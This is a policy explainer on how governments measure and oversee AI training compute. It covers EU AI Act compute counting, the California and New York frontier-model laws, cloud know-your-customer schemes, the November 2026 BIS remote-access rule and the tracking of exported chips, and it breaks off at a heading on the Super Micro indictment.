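Federal policy has since shifted its focus from the size of training runs to what models can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Agencies use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models it covers. The order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new system before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and companies no longer have to tell the federal government how much compute a run will use.

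### How the EU counts a training run

The EU AI Act is the only law in force that requires developers to file a compute figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's notification clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold, or after learning that it will.

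A two-week notification deadline would be far too long if it ran only from the moment training passed 10^25 FLOP. The 32,500 H100s would reach that threshold in about nine days, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could reach it in about nine hours. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell developers to estimate total compute before the main run starts and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is over the threshold. If the estimate is under the threshold, developers must keep a running total that includes any later training of the same model.

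The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the developer arrived at it. The guidelines offer the two usual formulas. One uses the hardware and the training time. The other, which suits most large language models, estimates six operations per parameter for every training token (a word or word fragment). Developers may use another method if, in their best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore estimate 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that actually took 1.28 × 10^25, and have no duty to notify. This matters little for frontier models, which exceed the threshold many times over.

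Deciding which compute to count leaves more room for judgment than adding it up. Developers must generally include all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic training data that is not public. For example, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If the developer builds on an existing model's parameters, the compute used to produce them counts too. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists reusing parts of older models as one way around thresholds, and this rule closes it, at least in principle.

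The guidelines don't count compute used for failed experiments, safety tests or training auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. They also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A developer could thus use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent and a small fraction of that to train the smaller model, which could fall below the threshold yet have much of the parent's ability. The parent would need its own notification if the developer planned to put it on the market. Compute that a finished model uses to answer questions doesn't count either, although *Beyond Training* points out that more of it can make a model more capable.

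These exclusions are reasonable for measuring the compute that went into a particular model, but they make the figure much harder to check. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Even an inspector with a complete record of a year's chip use would need the company's help to tell the model's jobs from experiments.

Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, has to enforce rules whose key terms the developers still partly define. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, so that companies would at least have to disclose their own.

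### What the Commission can do with the figure

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the company.

The notification duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Developers of models on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate a model directly (with access to its source code if necessary) and order a company to restrict or withdraw it (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a fine of 3% of global turnover would exceed €9 billion.

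In an explanation of what would change in August, the European Commission called technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and said its AI Office would use formal powers only when discussion is not enough. Even so, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mätzler also reports that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties.

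### California and New York

California's SB 53 was signed on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The statute's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require developers to report how many operations they used to anyone. Developers use that total to work out whether the law covers them, and the state receives other information.

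Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every three months, they must normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

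The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to these large developers. A startup with $400 million in revenue that trained a model with 10^26 operations and published nothing would be breaking the law, but it would not face this penalty. Even for a large company, $1 million is small compared with the cost of training. A 90-day run on 32,500 H100s uses about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $70 million even at the very low price of $1 an hour. A company could commit several violations, though, and most would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general than about the fine.

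SB 53 does more to help insiders come forward, because it bars developers from retaliating against employees who report violations to the attorney general. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster would know the size of a training run better than almost anyone, but might not be covered and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

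California's legislature seems to have noticed that outsiders cannot easily tell whom the law covers. By January 1, 2027, and every year thereafter, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. Hochul's office announced the penalties in the table when she signed the original bill.

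New York's regulator has more latitude to request compute figures than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules. The department could conceivably use that authority to require compute estimates like those filed in the EU. Both state laws also face some risk of federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 11, 2025, order in which Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

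### Whether anyone checks the number

No regulator appears to have independently measured or audited the compute used in a training run. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures, and that none had a technical way to confirm those figures or to establish that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The UK has no legal threshold and tests models by agreement with the companies. The EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, but they mostly give the AI Office a right to request more information from developers.

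The closest thing to an official calculation is in an annex to the Commission's guidelines, where the Commission works out the training compute of eight unnamed small models to illustrate the formulas. For at least two of them, it took its inputs from model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish. One model took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train. The Commission assumed that the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If it had assumed 30%, which is also normal for large runs, the result would have been about 4 × 10^23. Anyone with the model card could have made the same estimate, with the same uncertainty.

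The AI Office could now do better by asking for the inputs to both formulas and checking that the results are consistent. Meta, for example, voluntarily published both sets of inputs for Llama 3.1 405B. It trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100 hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so they must have averaged about 35% of their peak, which is plausible.

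If a developer with the same hardware record claimed to have used only a fifth as many tokens, its chips would appear to have run at 7% of peak, and the AI Office would ask why. To avoid the question, the developer would have to understate its chip-hours as well, and if it rented the chips, that figure would not match the cloud company's bills.

This kind of check would catch careless errors and clumsy lies. It would work much less well against a company that owned its chips and falsified all its records consistently, or that labeled part of the run as experiments. The AI Office sends its information requests to the model's developer, so even the cloud bills would normally come from the company being checked. Evaluating the finished model helps only a little, because two models with similar abilities can differ greatly in training compute. Researchers are working on ways to prove what a developer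 trained, but no regulator requires such proof.

Staffing will probably also limit checking. Christoph says the unit that oversees systemic-risk models is small and qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. Christoph cites a report by the policy organization Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What outsiders can estimate

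Epoch AI uses the same two formulas as the Commission when developers publish the inputs. Otherwise, it relies on press reports, estimates of the hardware, or the model's test scores, which it can compare with those of models whose compute is known. It also grades its confidence in its estimates. The 90% range extends about threefold in either direction for well-documented models and 31-fold for the most speculative estimates, such as the one for GPT-4.

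With errors that large, an estimate can show whether a model crossed a legal threshold only if the model is far from that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the possible range runs from under 10^24 to more than 6 × 10^26, which includes both the European and the American thresholds. xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is 50 times over the European threshold, so even a 31-fold error would leave it covered. Epoch AI would need an estimate of its best grade to place Grok 4 above California's threshold with the same confidence.

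Few of the leading closed models come with enough information for outsiders to estimate their training compute. OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute in 2023, and the other large American developers have mostly been just as secretive about their flagship models. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, found that training compute was among the subjects companies were most opaque about. Models with downloadable weights are easier to estimate because anyone can count the parameters, but the number of training tokens still has to come from the developer.

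Outside estimates can still help find known models that should have been reported. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders could compare such a list with Epoch AI's, and any large discrepancy would give the AI Office a reason to send a formal request.

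### Firms that report and runs that nobody declares

Self-reporting with penalties is probably good enough for the companies that build most frontier models. They announce their models, sell them in Europe and employ many people who would know if a filing were false. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) introduced a secure channel for such people to report violations. The companies also have little to gain from a false figure, because most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice and so have already accepted the safety duties that the threshold triggers. If a company's model is obviously at the frontier, a false filing would risk 3% of its turnover to hide what everyone already assumes.

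Income tax also relies on people declaring their own earnings, but employers and banks report separately to the tax office. The 2023 American order would have provided a similar second source for the largest clusters. Without one, a regulator can punish a false declaration once someone exposes it, but has no routine way to discover it.

Undeclared runs are a much more serious gap. The European duty applies to developers who place models on the EU market, so it does not cover a foreign military laboratory, or a company that trains a model abroad and keeps it for its own use. SB 53 covers internal use, but only by developers within California's jurisdiction. The Commission can designate a model that nobody reported, but only after becoming aware of it.

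*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that regulation would discourage secret runs because a developer outside the system would have trouble getting enough compute. It suggests giving only participating developers access to the newest AI chips. A developer that refused to report could not buy or rent them, so reporting would not depend only on honesty and the fear of fines. But this would work only if the companies selling and renting out the chips knew who their customers were.

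## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

Companies that rent out AI chips know the name each customer is billed under, but that name may not show who the customer is. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing power to vet their customers as banks do.

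Egan and Heim thought cloud providers could offer much finer control than chip exporters. An exporter decides once whether to sell a chip and can't take it back. A provider can rent a customer a few dozen chips, refuse the same customer ten thousand, and end the service at any time. Know-your-customer rules would also close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them. To spare ordinary customers the burden, the rules would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would adjust as the technology changed.

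Governments commonly use private companies as checkpoints in other industries. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites airlines, which verify passengers' identities and deny boarding to some of them, and laws that require cloud companies to report child sexual abuse material. The paper describes four roles a cloud provider could play in AI regulation. A securer protects models and data from theft, and a record keeper keeps high-level information about how much compute each customer uses. A verifier checks who customers are and whether certain statements about their work are true. An enforcer refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules.

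Cloud providers already do much of the security and record-keeping work because they need secure machines and accurate bills. Verification and enforcement would be a bigger change, because providers would have to investigate their own customers and sometimes refuse their business.

### From the invoice to the regulator

Under a know-your-customer scheme, a cloud provider would first establish the customer's identity. For a company, the provider would collect registration documents, an address and a means of payment, then work out who owns or controls the company. Ownership is the difficult part, because a Chinese AI developer can register a subsidiary in Singapore or ask a local firm to sign the contract on its behalf. The name on the account would then be genuine but reveal little about who is behind it.

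The provider would next add up the customer's chip-hours, which give a ceiling on the compute:

maximum compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second

An H100 running at its 16-bit peak would need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. A real training run, at 40% of peak, would need about 70 million. A provider that flagged every customer who reached 28 million H100-hours would therefore catch any 16-bit run of that size on its own machines, but it would also flag many customers who had used the hours to answer users' questions rather than to train a model. Because 8-bit training is twice as fast, the threshold for catching it would have to be 14 million hours.

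After a flag, the provider would ask the customer what it was doing, report to the government if the rules required it, and suspend the service if the customer had no right to use it. The report matters even when the provider sees nothing wrong. For example, a developer could rent 8,000 H100s from each of four companies for 90 days. Each provider would bill about 17 million chip-hours, well below the 28 million that triggers a flag, but the developer would have used 69 million in all. Only someone who receives figures from all four providers and knows that the accounts have the same owner can add them up. The threshold for reporting to the government would therefore have to be considerably lower than the amount of compute the government cares about.

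### What the provider can see

Besides billing records, a provider has data on how many chips a customer has reserved together, how busy they are, how much data passes between them and how much leaves the data center. It can also measure their power draw, and monitoring software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence helps operators collect such readings. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so the power draw rises and falls as they alternate between computing and exchanging results. Chips that serve users tend to be busiest during the users' waking hours.

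Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use such data to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute a job consumed, without reading the customer's code or data. They describe this as something providers could develop, not a product already in use. They also acknowledge that keeping the classification reliable when a customer tries to defeat it was an unsolved problem. For example, a customer could run dummy jobs to smooth out the power draw, though it would pay for the wasted chip-hours.

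A cloud provider can't see what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. To check, it would need access to the customer's code and data, or technology that lets customers prove such facts without revealing the rest. How much the provider sees also depends on the contract. Large AI developers often rent whole machines and run their own software on them, which leaves the provider with little more than network and power readings from outside the server.

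When the provider and the developer are the same company, there is no outside supplier to ask questions. Google, for example, trains its models on its own chips in its own buildings. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use too, so that a company can't avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. Even then, the company would only be filing a declaration about itself, like those the EU already collects.

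### Two American rules that came to nothing

The US Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud computing in January 2024. American providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including its beneficial owners, and make foreign resellers of their services do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. Commerce could have required providers to restrict access for particular customers or whole countries.

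The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's in that it had no compute threshold for identity checks, so a foreigner renting a single small server would have had to provide identification. It was narrower in that it left out American customers, as well as foreign cloud companies that owned American chips and didn't resell an American company's service. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to add American customers using compute on a frontier scale.

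Commerce had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021. That order remained in force, but Commerce appears never to have finished the rule.

The Biden administration had meanwhile tried to control where the chips themselves went. The AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies and quantity limits for most other countries. Small orders would have been exempt from the limits, but shipments of 3.2 million units of total processing performance or more, equal to about 200 H100s, would have required advance notice to BIS, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Approved data center operators could have imported chips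 without a license for each shipment if they accepted additional obligations. The rule would have given BIS considerable leverage over cloud companies abroad, because they would have needed its permission to grow.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS promised a replacement but did not establish what it would contain. For the next eighteen months, a foreign cloud company could usually still rent advanced American chips to a Chinese customer.

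### Chips that Chinese companies rented abroad

Renting was lawful because of how BIS interpreted the word "export". The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, however, BIS has since November 2023 required a license to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy H100s but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

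Press reports describe several such arrangements. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing data to train an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data center there, or about 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. The data center had asked the company to rent through a subsidiary registered in Malaysia instead of its Singapore one, because suppliers were looking more closely at Singapore. A provider that only had to match the customer's name to a local registration would have found no problem.

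In November 2025, the same newspaper traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to a data center in Indonesia. Nvidia had sold them to a server company called Aivres, which sold them to the Indonesian telecom operator Indosat. The user was INF Tech, a Shanghai company. The Financial Times reported the next month that Tencent had gained access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud company. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

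If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, ByteDance's plan would have given it the equivalent of 90,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for Huawei's entire Horinger campus. Tencent's 15,000 chips would equal roughly 37,500 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 78 days. The reports don't show that either company did such a run, and the ByteDance figure was a plan rather than an installed cluster.

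In each of these cases the chips were in the country where they were supposed to be, but a company that was not allowed to own them used them remotely from Shanghai or Beijing. An inspector who counted the chips and checked their serial numbers would have found nothing wrong. Controls on chips alone could not prevent this remote use, however well BIS enforced them. Journalists brought the cases to light, which suggests that no government was publishing a record of who rented large clusters, and perhaps none was collecting one.

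The government knew about the practice in general. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, argues that most of the Malaysian trade was a system the United States had chosen for good reasons. Chinese developers stayed dependent on American chips in places where American officials had some influence, but they also got the compute that the export controls were supposed to deny them.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

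BIS released a rule on renting on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. The press release states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an unusual arrangement for an export regulation. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence.)

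The text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), creates two separate license requirements.

| | Supplying data centers that serve Chinese and other listed customers | Shipping chips to higher-risk countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Any country outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Who needs a license | Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips, including a data center's owner or operator if the use changes later | Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips |
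| What triggers it | Knowledge that the data center will serve companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo | The destination |
| Size | Access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance | Any amount of covered chips |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier files reports |

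The American exemption applies only to the country license. An American company can bring chips into Malaysia without that license if the required reports are filed, but it would still need a license to rent a large cluster there to Tencent. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

Chip exporters and data centers must carry out "robust due diligence" to check whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This duty applies at each step of the supply chain, so a server company selling to a Malaysian cloud provider has to ask who the provider's customers will be, and the provider has to ask who is behind its tenants. The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a middleman rents chips and sublets them to a Chinese developer. BIS will review license applications case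 by case, so a Chinese customer above the threshold faces a review rather than an outright ban.

The threshold of 12 million is low, equivalent to around 760 H100s or roughly 300 B200s. It is measured in total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A cluster of 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP and just over a year to perform 10^25. The cluster uses about 1.1 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably, so BIS can enforce the limit only through records and informants.

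Because the threshold measures capacity, not chip-hours, a provider can check it when signing the contract, without metering use. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must count capacity across "linked" data centers, meaning those networked to share work and data as a unified whole. Under that wording, a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies would seem to stay below the threshold at each one, despite having 7,000 chips in total. If the customer then used them all for one training run over the internet, the sites might count as linked, but each provider would see only the activity on its own 700 chips.

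The exemption for recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products to show a user, is hard to apply because providers have to know what a customer is computing and can't easily see it. Online shops and social media companies run these systems on the same chips that train language models, and ByteDance both runs recommender systems and trains language models. A provider may be able to spot a difference in network or power patterns, but in practice it will probably rely on a signed statement from the customer.

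A data center that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements open to dispute. The rule formally controls the movement and use of chips, and BIS treats a switch to serving Chinese customers as a kind of transfer, even if the hardware stays in place. Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing the old carve-out for cloud computing, but not eliminating it.

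The rule does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), notes that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. American officials can inspect data centers in the United States more easily than ones in Malaysia, but that helps little if they have no rule to enforce.

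The Remote Access Security Act could settle both problems. The bill would amend the 2018 export control law so that Commerce could regulate remote access to a controlled item without having to find an export or a transfer. The House passed a version in 2024 that died in the Senate, and passed the bill again in January 2026. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, thought in November that it or something similar was likely to advance, but it had not become law by early December. The bill would mainly give Commerce authority, and Commerce would still have to write the rules on who checks whom.

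The new rule has been in force for just over two weeks, so the evidence on its effects concerns suppliers' reactions. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that chip sellers have refused to supply smaller cloud companies if any of their capacity goes to Chinese customers. The rule allows Chinese customers up to 12 million units, but a seller who can't monitor a tenant's usage finds it much simpler to allow none. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans.

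These reactions suggest that the rule puts pressure on companies, at least those that want more chips. They also make it much more damaging to disclose Chinese customers. A cloud company that would lose its chip supply by declaring a small Chinese tenant has a good reason not to investigate closely who owns the tenant.

### Auditing the cloud companies

Under any of these schemes, someone has to check that companies screen their customers properly. This is hardest when the government relies on companies it can hardly inspect. For example, in January 2026 BIS set terms in the Federal Register for licensed sales of some advanced chips to China. One condition required the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized users from gaining remote access, so the company doing the screening could itself be in China.

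Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose compute-provisioning audits, in which an auditor examines how much computing capacity a cloud company has provided to each customer. They say the method could be ready in about a year. They rate it as new to export control, medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive, since the auditor has to see the company's dealings with its customers.

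Such an audit would check whether the chip-hours a cloud company invoices, uses internally and leaves idle add up to its total capacity. A cloud with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its invoices cover 4 million and the company reports 1 million as idle or internal, the auditor would ask about the other 2.2 million. The auditor could also check power records, because chips listed as idle should not be drawing full power.

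The audit would expose an operator who left a customer off the books, but not a customer listed under a false name. A shell company that rents 2,000 chips and pays for them looks the same in the totals as an honest customer. The audit therefore has to be combined with checks on ownership, which Avellar and Grunewald also rate as medium. They recommend software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted companies. A customer can change hands the week after it passes, however, and they point out that the software works as a screen before a deal but not as continuing surveillance.

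They also suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. A furniture importer that rents 3,000 B200s, for example, would warrant a follow-up call. They wrote that cloud providers might adopt this check if BIS came to regulate cloud access, which it did three months after they first published the proposal. Still, they rate the method's effectiveness as low, and a shell company set up to evade the rules would describe itself as an AI startup.

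Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS has the resources to conduct audits alone and would let it accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. They argue that a check can be worth having even if a determined opponent could evade it, because evasion costs money. That is a fair standard for export controls, which are partly meant to cause delay and expense. An international agreement would need checks that are considerably harder to evade if one hidden training run would be a serious breach.

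### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Customers have good reason to dislike a scheme that makes their cloud provider collect information about them for a government. The largest cloud companies compete with some of the AI developers whose models they host, and could benefit from knowing when a rival started a large training run. Heim and colleagues reply that a scheme can rely on billing records and coarse technical data that providers mostly have already, without accessing customers' code or data. The threshold also exempts nearly all customers.

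That addresses the concern about ordinary users better than the concern about foreign governments. An Indonesian or Brazilian ministry may object to its cloud supplier reporting to the US government, even if the report contains only a name and a number of chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to public-sector customers. They suggest industry-led privacy standards and agreements with other governments, but neither had made much visible progress when BIS acted alone in November.

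The cost of the checks depends mostly on the threshold. Heim and colleagues had in mind customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, for whom a few days of lawyers' time is a small expense. The 2024 proposal would have applied to every foreign account, making it far more burdensome for the same benefit to AI oversight. The November threshold is closer to the original idea. A customer with 760 H100s would spend over $6 million a year even at $1 per chip-hour, so the provider can afford to investigate.

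Lost business is likely to cost more than the paperwork. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or canceled since the rule came out, according to a news summary (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The rule's drafters intended some of those losses. The rest may fall on companies in Malaysia or Thailand that have no Chinese customers but now have to wait for a license because of where they are.

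The oldest objection is that customers will go to a provider that asks fewer questions. This was hard to answer under the 2024 proposal, which covered only American cloud companies, because a Chinese developer could leave Amazon for a Malaysian company with the same Nvidia chips. Heim and colleagues thought success would depend on many countries adopting the scheme together. The November rule attaches the duty to American chip technology wherever the chips go, so it also covers a Malaysian provider that uses them. BIS can also threaten a country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

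Customers can still move to hardware that Washington doesn't control. Huawei's chips are slower and scarcer, but a Chinese developer that loses its data center in Johor has more reason to use them. Anderljung warned of this side effect in 2021. For a data center that already has its chips, BIS's stated penalty is a restriction on future exports. That is a serious threat to a cloud company planning to buy Nvidia's next generation, but a much weaker one to an operator that has all the chips it wants or bought them from a smuggler.

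## Tracking exported chips by paperwork and inspection

An AI chip that leaves the United States legally can still reach a place or user that its export rules do not allow, which is called diversion. BIS tries to prevent this mainly through shipping documents, checks on buyers and occasional visits, the same methods it uses for other controlled goods such as machine tools and aircraft parts. These methods work best early in a chip's journey, while large companies with compliance departments are handling it.

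### From Nvidia to a data center abroad

Avellar and Grunewald describe how Nvidia's chips reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others buy finished servers from a builder such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, and the rest go through distributors. The few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell mainly to resellers and rarely to the company that will use the chips. The resellers are a much bigger and looser group of small firms all over the world.

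Suppose an American builder sells a server with eight H100s through a distributor to a reseller in Singapore, which sells it to a data center in Malaysia. The builder keeps the purchase order, the invoice and a statement of who will use the server and for what. Before the server leaves the United States, the exporter must file the shipment details in a government system that BIS and customs officers can search. The carrier issues an air waybill and a tracking number, and the warehouse in Singapore logs the arrival. BIS has the authority to check all these records against each other, though Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically the agency does so.

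Sales records become much harder for American officials to obtain after the first foreign resale. The Singaporean reseller keeps its invoice to the data center, and American officials usually need help from the reseller or its government to see it. If the data center then sells the server to a broker, the only records may belong to people with good reason to hide them. The American export filing still lists a server delivered to Singapore, because these filings record shipments, not who holds the server afterward.

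Export law still applies after the paper trail ends, at least in principle. A foreign reseller that sends a controlled chip to China without a license breaks American law, and BIS can fine it without anyone else's permission. Imprisoning the people responsible requires an indictment and usually an extradition. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what later owners do only if they had "knowledge" that a buyer intended to divert the chips. BIS interprets knowledge fairly broadly. A seller that sees a red flag, such as an order far too large for the buyer's business, must ask questions, and a company may not "self-blind" by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing their plans. But a seller that asks reasonable questions and receives plausible lies has probably met its obligations.

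Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip through this network isn't feasible. They think document checks are mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't sell directly to prohibited customers.

### What BIS can check

BIS can send an officer to check whether goods are where they should be. These end-use checks happen before BIS grants a license or after delivery. In the early 2020s BIS made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of them a year, across all controlled goods and all countries. It had about 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would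 not be enough.

An officer who reaches a data center also needs to know what should be in it. License applications and export filings show BIS the quantities sent to a buyer over the years, but ordinary record-keeping rules don't require the buyer to keep an inventory. Data centers that BIS has approved in advance, called Data Center Validated End Users, are an exception and must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Because the program is voluntary, the operators most likely to divert chips probably don't apply.

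The November 2026 rule should improve records for the five countries where advanced chips now need a license, since it also covers transfers within those countries. An honest reseller in Malaysia will have to tell BIS about a sale that previously left no American record, unless the exemption for American-owned companies applies. Smugglers won't apply for licenses, but BIS will have a better list to compare with what its officers find.

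Avellar and Grunewald rate the available methods by how reliably they would expose a violation. Their ratings for chip tracking and buyer screening follow.

| Method | In use already? | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Mostly | Low | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| Thorough screening of buyers | Yes | Medium | Incomplete ownership data; no monitoring after the sale |
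| Outside audits of that screening | Mostly | Medium | Sellers may leave customers out |
| On-site inspection | Yes | High | Labor, travel and staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras in the data center | Mostly | Medium | Fake video |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Mostly | Medium | Fake or staged video |
| Recalling chips at random | No | High | Needs a registry of chips and owners |

"High" means a method would be difficult to evade even for a well-funded buyer with a government behind it, and "low" means a moderately resourced smuggler could defeat it alone. The researchers say the ratings are their own judgments, not test results. They also give a "high" to timing a chip's replies to a trusted server. The rating for on-site inspection is the hardest to accept without conditions, because the largest smuggling case so far involved people who prepared for an inspection.

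### The Super Micro indictment

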